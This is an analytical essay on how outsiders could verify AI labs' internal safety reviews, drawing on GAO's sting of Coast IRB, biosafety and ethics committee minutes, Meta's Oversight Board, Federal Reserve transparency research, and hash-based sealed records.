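GAO's test is more useful as evidence about audits than as an estimate of how often boards fail. One board out of three gave approval, but that sample is tiny, and GAO had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked light. Coast's minutes showed a meeting of the full board, a request for changes and a vote with exact numbers, so an inspector who checked only those items would have found little wrong. The FDA had inspected Coast in 2008 and afterwards sent it a warning letter because an unqualified person had approved a recruitment advertisement that qualified reviewers had found unacceptable. Coast submitted a plan to improve its procedures.

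The FDA took a much harder view after GAO told it what was wrong with the study. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists the board's failures, which included not determining whether the risks were reasonable. Inspectors usually leave that kind of judgement alone, but a board's reasoning is far easier to fault when somebody has planted the error and can point to it.

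### Does anyone measure whether boards protect people?

GAO concluded in 2023 that neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect research subjects, although official bodies had been asking for such an assessment since 1998. There are no validated measures of how well boards do this. If nobody is injured in a trial, the reason might be the board, the doctors, the sponsor or luck. GAO suggested several ways to assess boards, including giving them mock proposals to see whether they identify the main ethical issues.

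The health department agreed, and its agencies held several meetings with experts. By December 2025 GAO had closed this recommendation as implemented, while noting that the department had not introduced any new measure. Progress on inspections has also been slow. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it does now, and OHRP has lost staff. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards, which are commercial and don't belong to a research institution, at least once every five years. These boards review about half of FDA-regulated research but had made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection.

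Researchers can also compare how different boards handle the same study. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 on an observational study that needed approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Thirty-one sites required full review, ten required expedited review, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. At least some of those decisions look hard to defend, but the comparison doesn't show which. SACHRP argues that boards can justifiably reach different conclusions about the same proposal, because the ethical principles they apply can conflict. Reasonable people may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. GAO's fictitious study avoids much of this difficulty because whether the FDA had cleared the device is a question of fact.

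### Seeded cases in an AI lab

A seeded case is a fictitious submission with a known fault, sent to test whether a review body notices it. GAO's test suggests how one might work at a lab. A made-up security company could ask the invented lab to switch off its filter against hacking requests, and claim in its application that the safety committee had already approved the same arrangement for a sister company. The committee would have no record of that approval. Before submitting the case, the tester would write down what a competent reviewer must notice and leave the note with someone outside the lab, so that nobody could change the definition of success afterwards.

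A test case measures different things depending on where it enters the lab. GAO wrote directly to the boards, which tested how well they reviewed what reached them. If the tester applied through the lab's sales team instead, the case would also test whether applications reach the committee, because the sales staff might never forward it. The tester would also need to include some sound applications, since a committee that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

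The test also needs many cases. If a committee catches all ten seeded faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 30 out of 30 to bring that limit below 10%. Using 30 fictitious customers a year might be feasible at a large lab, but using 30 fictitious frontier models would not be. Even one would be hard to hide from reviewers who know what the company is training.

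Somebody senior would have to know about the test to stop an approved case from going ahead, and might be tempted to warn the committee. It would be safer for an outsider to choose the cases and their dates, but reviewers might still discover the test on their own. When congressional staff asked Coast for its papers on the fictitious device in March 2009, its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, wondered why they had picked that study. He told Medical Device Daily that he checked the clearance and the doctors' licences and soon realised the trial was a fraud. Coast could have made the same checks before it approved the study about four months earlier.

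Dueber told Congress that the investigation had cost Coast more than $100,000 and led to at least five job losses, and that a conference of industry leaders would have been a better way to find out what needed fixing. Coast also argued that GAO had committed mail and wire fraud and broken Virginia law by forging a medical licence. GAO and Congress maintained that the investigation was within their powers. An academic or journalist who ran a similar test on an AI lab could not rely on that defence, so in practice most testers would need the lab's consent.

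Consent would also make the deception easier to justify. The lab could tell its reviewers that a few cases each year will be fictitious, without saying which. The tests would still take time from reviewers who may have urgent real cases waiting, and a realistic proposal on a subject such as biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. For such subjects, it would be better to plant an administrative fault, such as a missing test report, than a scientific one.

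Coast's closure is another reason for caution. It was overseeing about 300 active studies, and the FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protection. Coast still agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated work, and within days it announced that it was closing, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Caught in Federal Sting* (2009). No lab would volunteer for a test that could shut it down. Under a more realistic agreement, the tester would publish how many faults the lab caught and missed over a whole year, and the lab would have time to correct its procedures.

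Seeded cases would do little to test a committee's independence, because the lab loses no revenue by turning away a fictitious customer. A committee could catch every planted fault and still give in to a chief executive who wanted to release a real model by the end of the quarter.

### Facebook and Stanford borrow the form

Facebook set up its own research review after a public outcry over one of its experiments. For one week in January 2012, it altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether showing them fewer positive or negative posts would change the mood of what they wrote. The results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014, and people objected largely because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. Some of the researchers were from Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB had decided that the study didn't need its review because Facebook had run the experiment itself.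 The journal's editor later expressed concern about the lack of consent but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules.

Facebook announced stricter internal review that October. Two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the system in a law journal in 2016. Managers screened research proposals and referred the more sensitive ones to a standing group of employees with varied expertise. The article gave outsiders a procedure to hold the company to, but no inspector could check the group's records against it. Every IRB must also include someone unaffiliated with its institution, and Facebook's group had no such member.

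The FDA's rules tell IRBs not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy. A lab that copied the IRB criteria would therefore exclude many of the risks people want AI reviewed for. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers such risks. Researchers applying to an AI grant programme there had to describe the risks their project posed to society and explain how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then commented, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers could not receive the money until the process was complete.

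Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the scheme, published an evaluation of its first year in 2021. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The respondents were also judging a process that controlled their funding, and the evaluation did not measure whether any project became less harmful. The scheme's coverage is easier to verify than its benefits, because somebody with the lists of grants and completed reviews could check that every funded project had gone through the panel.

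In 2019, Jordan proposed modeling AI oversight on the biosafety committees that oversee genetic engineering, with some features of IRBs and closer scrutiny of riskier projects. None of the practitioners Hadley and colleagues interviewed considered IRBs sufficient for AI, partly because IRBs cover only research, and companies seldom have to use them.

### Could inspectors do the same at a lab?

The FDA and OHRP can insist on seeing a review board's records because drug companies need the government's permission to sell their products and universities need federal grants. Stanford's panel had similar leverage because it could withhold funding. An AI lab generally pays for its own research and can release a model in the United States without federal approval, so it loses little by withholding a project from its reviewers or refusing to show an inspector its files.

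Labs also lack common rules. The FDA's criteria have been in force since 1981, and although boards still apply them differently, inspectors all use the same text. AI labs write their own standards and can revise them when they become inconvenient. An auditor could usefully verify that a lab had followed the version in force on a given day, but a lab with lax rules would pass more easily than one with strict rules.

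Another objection, that a lab's reviewers work for the lab, also applies in part to IRBs. Most IRBs belong to universities and review the work of colleagues. Independent IRBs earn their income from reviews, and by 2021 they handled 48% of the research on certain experimental drugs, up from 25% in 2012. The FDA gave its worst rating in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% overall, although these figures don't show whether commercial pressure was the cause. IRBs do have two advantages over a lab's safety committee, since at least one member comes from outside and the members' superiors cannot reverse a refusal.

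The best reply to these objections is that an auditor can check procedure even where people disagree about ethics. Two auditors with opposite views on whether a model should exist can still agree on whether three of the five committee members attended and whether they voted before the release. At the invented lab, an FDA-style inspector would probably find that three customers had the model on Monday, if the inspector could see the customer records as well as the minutes. Interviews might show that two members had read only the summary, and a follow-up review could show that the sales team had switched off the hacking filter.

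Coast's board held a full meeting and recorded its vote, but its review was still poor. SACHRP adds that a board may concentrate on whatever inspectors measure and neglect the rest, as schools do when they teach to the test. Both are reasons not to treat a procedural audit as proof of a sound decision, but such an audit can still be useful. GAO learned from Coast's minutes how the board had come to waive a risk assessment for the device.

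A lab could do much of this without a law. It could record the same five things in its minutes, bar executives from approving what the committee has refused, and hire an inspector under contract, as companies hire financial auditors. Experience with accreditation suggests that few labs would do this unless a customer or a government insisted. A lab could also end the contract after a bad report, whereas an IRB that refuses an FDA inspection risks the agency refusing to consider trials the IRB approved.

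## What does a published decision log show, and what can it leave out?

Instead of admitting inspectors, a lab could publish a decision log that lists the cases its reviewers have considered, the outcome of each and perhaps the reasons. Anyone could then compare the log with what they already know. Biologists, medical researchers and one social media company have kept public records of this kind for long enough to show what they include and leave out.

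### Biosafety committees

In the United States, an institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, generally needs an institutional biosafety committee to approve experiments that alter an organism's DNA. These committees date from 1976 and number in the thousands. NIH has long required them to give their minutes to anyone who asks. In 2004, Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, requested minutes from 390 committees, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Many universities declined, and Hammond said that Utah State had no record of its committee ever meeting. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, in the student newspaper The UCSD Guardian, gives the number of committees as 439 and says the group found that fewer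 than 5% provided "adequate" public oversight. The percentage is weaker evidence than the missing records because the group was campaigning on the issue and set its own standard of adequacy.

Undark later repeated the exercise on a small scale by asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes. After six weeks, none had sent any. Four eventually did, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. A record that is already online is much more useful to outsiders than the right to request one.

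Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), committees must now post the minutes of every meeting held from June 1, 2025, as soon as they have approved and redacted them, and NIH publishes the members' names and roles. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* adds that the minutes must stay online for at least five years. They should list who attended, which motions passed, and for each project the lead researcher, the title, the safety precautions and the committee's rationale. They need not be transcripts or attribute remarks to individuals. An institution may redact trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not facts that are widely available elsewhere, such as the organisms named in a published grant. Outsiders can check for that kind of improper redaction by looking up the grant.

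The entries are short, but some show outsiders what the committee approved and what it still wanted from the researcher. In Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025), the committee approved "with edits" registration Safety0001143, a study of the genes that make group B strep harmful. The entry gives the containment level, confirms that the staff had completed their training, and lists the points the researcher had to clarify. Other entries are less informative. A committee at Nova Southeastern University (2025) approved a study of fluorinated pollutants and tooth development by six votes to none, and the entry has nothing under the heading "Discussion".

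The Nova study may not have involved engineered DNA, in which case NIH's rules did not require an entry. Minutes from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) include a note to members that they need not post anything about research outside the NIH guidelines. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake the posted minutes for a record of everything the committee reviews.

Small details in a committee's published records can help readers a lot. Texas State's *IBC Meeting Minutes Transparency* lists the meeting of December 9, 2025 as cancelled, so readers won't wonder whether its minutes are missing. The minutes of NIH's own committee (NIH, 2025) identify an unaffiliated member among those present, which helps outsiders check the committee's independence. But Virginia Tech's lawyers review the minutes there before they go online, and readers can't tell whether the lawyers asked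 for softer wording.

NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that ignores the guidelines, but an NIH official told Undark that the agency does not audit the committees. Much of the checking is therefore left to people who read the posted minutes.

### New Zealand's ethics committees

New Zealand is unusual in publishing much fuller minutes of the committees that review its health research. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, which compared four other countries as of about 2011, found that Canada kept such records secret and that most American states did not make them public. In Finland, people could see the notes only if the committee accepted their reason for asking. Some of those notes identified projects by code and explained decisions in standard phrases.

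NTA Health and Disability Ethics Committee's *Minutes* (2025) cover eight applications considered on April 15 of that year. The first was for a trial of a type of donated blood on rescue helicopters, where about a third of patients would be too badly injured to consent. The entry gives the case number, the sponsor, and the names of the researchers who attended, and records that no committee member declared a conflict of interest. It separates the ethical issues the researchers had resolved from those they hadn't. The committee asked, for instance, why the trial could not wait for the results of a similar British one, and what would happen to helicopter patients who received the experimental blood without being in the study. It declined the application "by consensus" and listed what a new version would need. This is enough detail for an outsider to dispute the decision, but readers can't tell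 from "by consensus" whether any member had doubts.

A routine detail in the same minutes raises a procedural question that nobody meant to raise. A table lists when each member's term expires, and for six of the seven members, including the chair, that date had already passed when the committee met. The members may have been entitled to stay on until the government replaced them, or the table may have been out of date. Outsiders can't tell which, but they can ask about it specifically.

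The committees also let the public check the minutes against the meeting. According to Health and Disability Ethics Committees' *Meeting dates, venues and minutes*, anyone who emails a week ahead can watch online. The same rules for minutes apply to the extra meetings the committees hold when applications pile up. This is useful because a review body is most likely to skip steps when it is busy or rushed. The main drawback is delay, since the Central Health and Disability Ethics Committee uploads its minutes only after confirming them at its next meeting.

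### Meta's Oversight Board

Biosafety minutes seldom reveal whether a researcher obeyed the committee. The Oversight Board, which judges whether Meta was right to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up, publishes more about compliance. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post, normally within seven days. The board's wider recommendations about Meta's rules are only advice, but Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days. The board then tracks each recommendation and separates those that published information shows Meta has implemented from those that Meta only says it has implemented. Published information would confirm few of the statements AI labs make about their own safeguards.

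When members disagree, the board also publishes the minority's view in its decision, but it doesn't name the members who held that view or the panel that drafted the decision. Readers can therefore follow the argument without being able to pressure a particular person.

A published decision is still limited by what the company gives the board. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. The board reported this in its decision, so readers knew that information was missing. They had no such warning about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent accounts an extra layer of review before Facebook removed their posts. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had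 covered 5.8 million users, and the board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

Meta can also change the rules the board uses to decide cases, even while the board keeps its record of those cases in good order. This happened in January 2025, when Meta loosened its policy on hateful speech. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the change hastily and outside its regular procedure.

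### What AI labs publish instead

The closest thing to a decision log that most labs publish is a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and consists mainly of test results and descriptions of safeguards. The test results are evidence for a decision but don't record the decision itself. For example, a card can show how often a model refused dangerous requests without showing who considered that rate acceptable.

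Some system cards contain a sentence or two that would belong in a decision log. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, published in April 2025, reported that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for severe risks. That identifies the body, the question and the answer, but omits the date, the vote and the separate decision by OpenAI's leadership to release the models. The later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra named no approving body.

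Anthropic has come closer to recording a decision. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it was applying its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Outsiders could therefore see the decision, the reason for it and the company's uncertainty. Anthropic's current risk reports must explain why the company thinks it acceptable to go ahead, which makes them the best source on reasoning that any of these labs offers. But each report makes a case about danger that covers far more than a single vote, and the public version is redacted, so only people with inside access can judge what was left out. Outsiders also can't work out from the reports how many times in a year Anthropic's reviewers said no.

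Readers of a log also need rules to check its entries against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are to be expected when a young industry is measured against such standards, and they reflect what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If a policy says only that a lab may consider a pause, no log entry could show that the lab had broken the policy.

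Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions, and that without a change log outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic's online policy history partly addresses this problem. A lab would have to record in its decision log which version of the policy the reviewers applied.

### An entry for the invented lab

The table below shows what the invented lab might have published about its Thursday release. Its committee reviews models, research projects and unusual customers, and numbers cases in the order they arrive.

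| Field | Entry | Claim it helps outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-031 | Existence, coverage |
| Submitted | October 26 | Timing |
| Question | May the lab offer Model M, under that name, to paying customers? | Coverage |
| Rules applied | Release policy, version 4 | Procedure |
| Decided | Tuesday, November 10, 4:10 pm | Timing |
| First permitted use by customers | Thursday, November 12 | Timing |
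| Members voting | 5 of 5 | Procedure |
| Members who confirmed reading the full test report | 3 of 5 | Procedure |
| Conflicts declared | One: the chair's bonus depends on launches this quarter | Independence |
| Outcome | Approved with one condition | Effect |
| Votes against | 1 | Independence |
| Condition | The filter against hacking requests stays on for every customer | Effect |
| Main reason | The model could help unskilled attackers, but the filter stopped nearly all test requests | Reasoning |
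| Main objection | The testers had only four days to attack the filter | Reasoning |
| Check on the condition | Due December 10; result to follow | Effect |
| Withheld | Successful attacks on the filter (security); legal advice (privilege); members' votes by name (candour) | All |

A published log entry is most useful to people who already have evidence to compare it with. For example, a customer who received the model on Monday has an invoice that contradicts an entry giving a later date for "first permitted use". Before the log was published, she had no reason to think that her early access was irregular.

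Publishing the condition also lets outsiders recognize a violation. If the sales team switches off the filter for one big customer, somebody there may notice that the model has become unusually helpful with hacking, but only someone who has read the log would know that this violates the terms of the release. Anyone can also see whether the lab misses the December check it promised, although the lab would be reporting on itself.

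The field for how many members read the test report reveals a fault that the vote count hides. "Members voting: 5 of 5" was true of the invented meeting, but on its own it would have concealed that two members had read only a summary. With a separate count of readers, those two must either admit this or make a false statement that a colleague could expose. Designers of a log can look for faults that reviewers might commit without lying, and add a field for each.

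The log is weakest as evidence of the committee's independence and reasoning. Outsiders know about the chair's bonus only because she declared it. One vote against suggests that dissent was possible in that committee, but it doesn't show what consequences the dissenter faced, and a year of unanimous votes could mean that members were afraid to dissent or that the cases were easy. The published reason lets outsiders argue that four days of testing was too short, but it can't prove that the committee based its decision on the filter rather than a rival's launch.

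A long series of numbered cases decided by a stable membership is better evidence that a review committee exists than a single entry, because a recently improvised committee would be unlikely to have one. The lab could still have written the whole series just before publishing it, so outsiders also need a way to confirm when the entries were written and that they haven't been changed since.

The "withheld" row is a small burden for the lab and prevents a good deal of suspicion. Without it, a blank could mean either that the lab received no legal advice or that it hid the advice it received. If the log names each omission and the reason for it, readers can notice if the lab starts citing "security" to withhold even the date of the vote.

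### Cases that nobody submitted

If the invented lab publishes 31 flawless entries for the year, outsiders still don't know how many there should have been. The committee saw everything if the answer is 31, but missed more than a third if it is 50. More detail in the entries can't solve this missing-denominator problem.

Undark reports that in a 2010 survey of biosafety committees, nearly 30 institutions admitted having no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached review. Their minutes could have recorded every review accurately and still left out experiments that never reached the committee. Outsiders can find such gaps only by comparing the minutes with a second list compiled for another purpose.

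Hammond (2007) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* that the Sunshine Project asked every registered biosafety committee for three years of minutes and selected 100 institutions with laboratories at the second-highest containment level or above. It then searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to require such a laboratory, and checked whether each institution's minutes mentioned those grants.

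| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| A review of every matching grant | 2 |
| A review of at least half | 11 |
| A review of some, but less than half | 28 |
| No review of any | 27 |
| No such grants in the databases | 32 |

Of the 100 institutions, 68 had grants to match against their minutes. The minutes accounted for every grant at two of the 68 (3%) and for none at 27 (40%). Hammond's conclusion that full verification was impossible at 98% of the institutions is overstated, because it counts the 32 that had no grants to match. An unmatched grant may still have been reviewed. At 73 of the 100 institutions, the minutes did not routinely identify the organism, so a committee might have reviewed a grant thoroughly and described it too vaguely for anyone to recognise. Some minutes also recorded work on anthrax and plague that matched no federal grant, which suggests that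 the grant databases had gaps too.

An AI lab's decision log and its list of released products need a common label. If the log refers to "Project Heron" and customers buy "Model M", outsiders can't match the two. The lab should use the public name in the log, or add it to the entry on the day of release.

With common labels, outsiders could check the log against their own list of events that should have gone to review: model launches, new versions offered to programmers, research papers on dangerous capabilities, and announced deals with armed forces. If they drew 59 events at random from the list and found every one in the log, they could be 95% confident that the log was missing fewer than about 5% of events of that kind. They would learn almost nothing about internal models, abandoned projects or confidential customers, since those leave no public trace.

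Numbering cases in order of submission helps outsiders notice when one has been withdrawn. If a manager withdraws case 31 after hearing that the committee dislikes it, the published log skips from 30 to 32, and the lab has to explain the gap. This wouldn't work with the New Zealand committee's numbers. Its eight applications in April 2025 had numbers scattered between 21130 and 22729, so a missing one wouldn't be obvious.

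Labs may refuse to publish even a total because it could hint at unannounced projects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty with data on how far AI systems are taking over AI research, including their use in high-stakes decisions. It suggests that companies share the most sensitive measures only with auditors or key officials, and that governments might collect them in confidence and combine them into industry-wide figures. An auditor could likewise receive the list of a lab's internal models and publish only the share that had gone through review. The public would have to trust the auditor about coverage but could still check the rest of the log itself.

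### Does publicity spoil the discussion?

The main objection to publishing a log is that it would make reviewers less frank. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, because its members once discovered that a record existed of everything they had said.

Federal Reserve staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write minutes, and they kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. Most members assumed the recordings were erased and didn't learn about the transcripts until October 1993. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts, old and new, after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare how the committee talked before and after most members knew that transcripts were kept.

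For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member voiced agreement or disagreement with the interest-rate proposal of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Voting members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew that transcripts would be published. This supports the objection that publication discourages open dissent, although Greenspan's reputation was also growing in those years, which could have had the same effect.

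Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with that problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Greenspan's growing reputation should have affected both groups, while newcomers had more to gain or lose from how they looked in a transcript. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the words of each speech into topics, and also counted things like numbers and questions. After 1993, newcomers brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, but joined less in the back-and-forth about what to do with interest rates. Publicity seems to have made them both better prepared and more cautious. The researchers then measured whose topics colleagues took up later, found that the newcomers had gained influence, and concluded that the benefit was probably larger than the harm. Influence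 is an indirect measure, however, because a member can shape the conversation without improving the decision.

In a laboratory, researchers can check directly whether a committee decided correctly, because they know the right answer. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes had small committees discuss a question and vote on it. Each member had private information of varying accuracy and a reason to look competent. In one version outsiders saw only the committee's decision, in another they also saw how each member had voted, and in a third they saw the discussion too. Transparency made members worse at pooling what they knew, both when they talked and when they voted, and changed the committees' error rates sharply. Members still shared more than the theory had predicted. The experiment is cleaner than the Federal Reserve studies but more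 artificial, since its subjects had no outside reputation at stake and no weeks of preparation in which publicity could make them work harder.

These studies are strong evidence against publishing transcripts of an AI lab's safety meetings, but much weaker evidence against a log like the invented one, which includes nobody's remarks. The Federal Reserve was already publishing its members' votes by name before 1993, so the change that Meade and Stasavage measured came from making the discussion public. The public votes also left out much of the disagreement. In an earlier article (2005), Meade found that members disagreed with the chairman's proposal about 30% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of the official votes were dissents. A low dissent count in a lab's log might understate doubts just as badly.

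### Delay, anonymous votes and reasons without transcripts

The most familiar remedy is to delay publication. This works well for secrets that go stale, such as an attack on a filter that the lab has since repaired. It does less for candour, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed their behaviour even though nobody would read their words for five years. Delay also weakens a log as a check on timing and effect. The customer with an early copy of Model M can act on a log entry in November, but a year later the release is long past and the employee who received the copy may have left. The invented lab would do better to publish the dates, outcome and condition at once and delay only the fields that need it.

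Anonymous votes protect reviewers from strangers but not from the chief executive, who decides their pay and probably knows who voted against. A small committee also weakens anonymity. With five members, a 5–0 vote reveals everyone's position, and the lab's employees can often guess who dissented in a 4–1 vote. A lab could instead report a yearly total, such as nine dissents across 31 cases, which would hide individuals better but prevent outsiders from seeing which releases were contested. For a major release, I think most readers would want the count for that case.

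Publishing reasons without a transcript is the most promising of the three. NIH asks for this, New Zealand's committees do it at length, and the Federal Reserve's minutes, now published three weeks after each meeting, summarise the arguments without saying who made them. Reviewers can then speak bluntly in the meeting, and the public can still criticise the reasons. But the reasons could turn into formulas, like the standard phrases in the Finnish notes. Requiring each entry to cite a particular test result and the strongest objection would make that harder, because these differ from case to case.

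If the lab's communications staff write those reasons, the objection may come out much milder than the one the committee heard. To guard against this, a lab could follow the Oversight Board, which prints the minority's view. The member who voted against the release in the invented example could write the "main objection" field herself, unsigned, and lawyers could remove secrets but not change her wording.

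## Can a lab prove that a secret record has not been changed?

The invented lab could have written all 31 entries in its decision log the night before it published them, or rewritten the confidential minutes behind an entry after something went wrong. Sealed records address both problems. The lab keeps each record confidential but publishes a short digital fingerprint of it, which anyone who later sees the record can use to check whether it has changed. The method is inexpensive and reliable, but it can't show that the record was true.

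### Sealing one record

The fingerprint, called a hash, comes from a public formula that turns a file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used of these formulas, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the file is a one-line vote or a 400-page test report. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the minutes gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

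A hash alone doesn't keep a short record secret, because outsiders can guess what it contains. Suppose the lab hashes a form that records each of the five committee members' votes as "for", "against" or "abstain". There are only 3⁵ = 243 ways to fill in the form. Anyone who knows the layout can hash all 243 in well under a second and see which one matches the lab's hash.

The lab can prevent such guessing by adding a random secret to the record before hashing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses a random string of 256 bits, which has more than 10⁷⁷ possible values. The lab needs a new string for each record because it has to disclose the string when it opens the record, and anyone could then use that string to guess the contents of other records hashed with it.

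Cryptographers call the result a commitment. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) compares it to a document in a sealed envelope, except that nobody needs to guard the envelope. To open it, the lab hands over the record and the random string, and the recipient recomputes the hash. If the lab refuses, or claims to have lost the string, observers know that something is wrong but not what. The paper suggests that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the record, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The lab could make a claim of a lost string less plausible by giving every committee member a copy. It might consider this a drawback, because a member who leaked the minutes could then prove that they were genuine.

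Hash functions can also weaken with age. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new AI-discovered attacks on several encryption and signature schemes. The gains against two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, were limited, and none of the attacks affected systems in use. SHA-1 was already obsolete, since researchers had produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Because a lab writes its own records, a dishonest one could use that kind of attack to prepare a flattering and an unflattering version with the same hash before sealing either. Records that must last for decades need resealing with a newer function before the old one fails.

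### One hash for a thousand records

A lab that reviews customers' requests as well as models might have 1,024 records in a year. It could publish a hash of each record, or combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only one. To build the tree, the lab joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. Repeating this nine more times leaves a single hash, called the root, which would change if any record were changed.

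Suppose the lab later opens record 31 to an auditor, who wants to check that it was in the tree. The auditor hashes the record and combines the result with the hash of record 32, which the lab supplies. The auditor then combines that result with the hash covering records 29 and 30, then with the one covering records 25 to 28, and so on up to the hash covering records 513 to 1,024. The lab supplies ten hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes in total. If the final result matches the published root, record 31 was in the tree. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,023 records, provided each has its own random secret.

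The proofs stay small even for very large logs, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes. A similar proof can show that this month's tree contains everything in last month's tree, unchanged and in the same order.

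The lab can use the same method inside a record. The invented log entry had 16 fields, from the case number to the list of withheld material. If the lab hashes each field separately, with its own random secret, it can reveal the date of the vote without revealing the legal advice. The proof for one of the 16 fields takes four hashes, or 128 bytes.

This protects only people who have kept the root. If the lab alone holds it, the lab can alter a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. It might also show one root to the public and another to its auditor. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about automated decisions, notes that catching this requires outside help, such as independent witnesses who compare what they received.

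### Who vouches for the date?

An independent timestamp solves part of the problem. The lab sends the root to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result without seeing the records. In the European Union, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity. *Mandato* (2026), another proposal for recording AI agents' actions, would use such timestamps for its logs. Kroll and colleagues suggest the older method of printing the commitment in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

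A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time. If the invented lab timestamps its minutes at 4:30 on Tuesday afternoon, it can't have written them after that, but it may have written them on Monday, before the committee met. The lab could make it harder to write the minutes early by including a number that nobody could have known before the meeting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers for purposes like this. Someone could still add the number to minutes drafted the day before.

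The lab could also seal two sets of minutes, one approving the release and one refusing it, and later open whichever looked better. Both would have genuine timestamps. To prevent this, the lab would have to allow one sealed record per case number and add corrections as new entries. If it wants to keep the number of cases confidential, it could publish only a weekly root and let an auditor check the numbering.

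Anthropic already runs a sealed ledger for software flaws, though not for ethics reviews. It uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software and has to keep the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes a hash of each finding and later releases the file, so that anyone can recompute the hash. Withdrawn findings keep their hash and date in the ledger. An ethics review ledger could copy this rule to stop a lab from quietly removing an embarrassing case.

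The ledger is weaker evidence of dates. Anthropic (2026) states that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months, which made its public dates misleading. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's own description supports the point about dates. This may not matter much for software flaws, but for a release decision, the date supplied by the lab is what outsiders are trying to check.

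### Opening 59 records at random

An auditor can check a random sample instead of opening all 1,024 records. Suppose 51 of the records, about 5%, have a defect such as a missing signature. Each record drawn has about a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that 59 in a row are sound is about 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record.

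The lab must publish the root before anyone chooses the sample, or it could repair the chosen records. It also mustn't control how the sample is drawn. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that picked the numbers and used that software to buy winning tickets. They recommend combining random values from several sources so that no single party can steer the result.

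If staff had never sent those 51 cases to the committee, the tree would contain only the 973 sound records, and the auditor would find nothing wrong whether they opened 59 or all 973. Published logs have the same missing-denominator problem, and cryptography doesn't solve it. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, while its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Readers know about the others because the company published the larger number, and the hashes would have looked the same if it hadn't.

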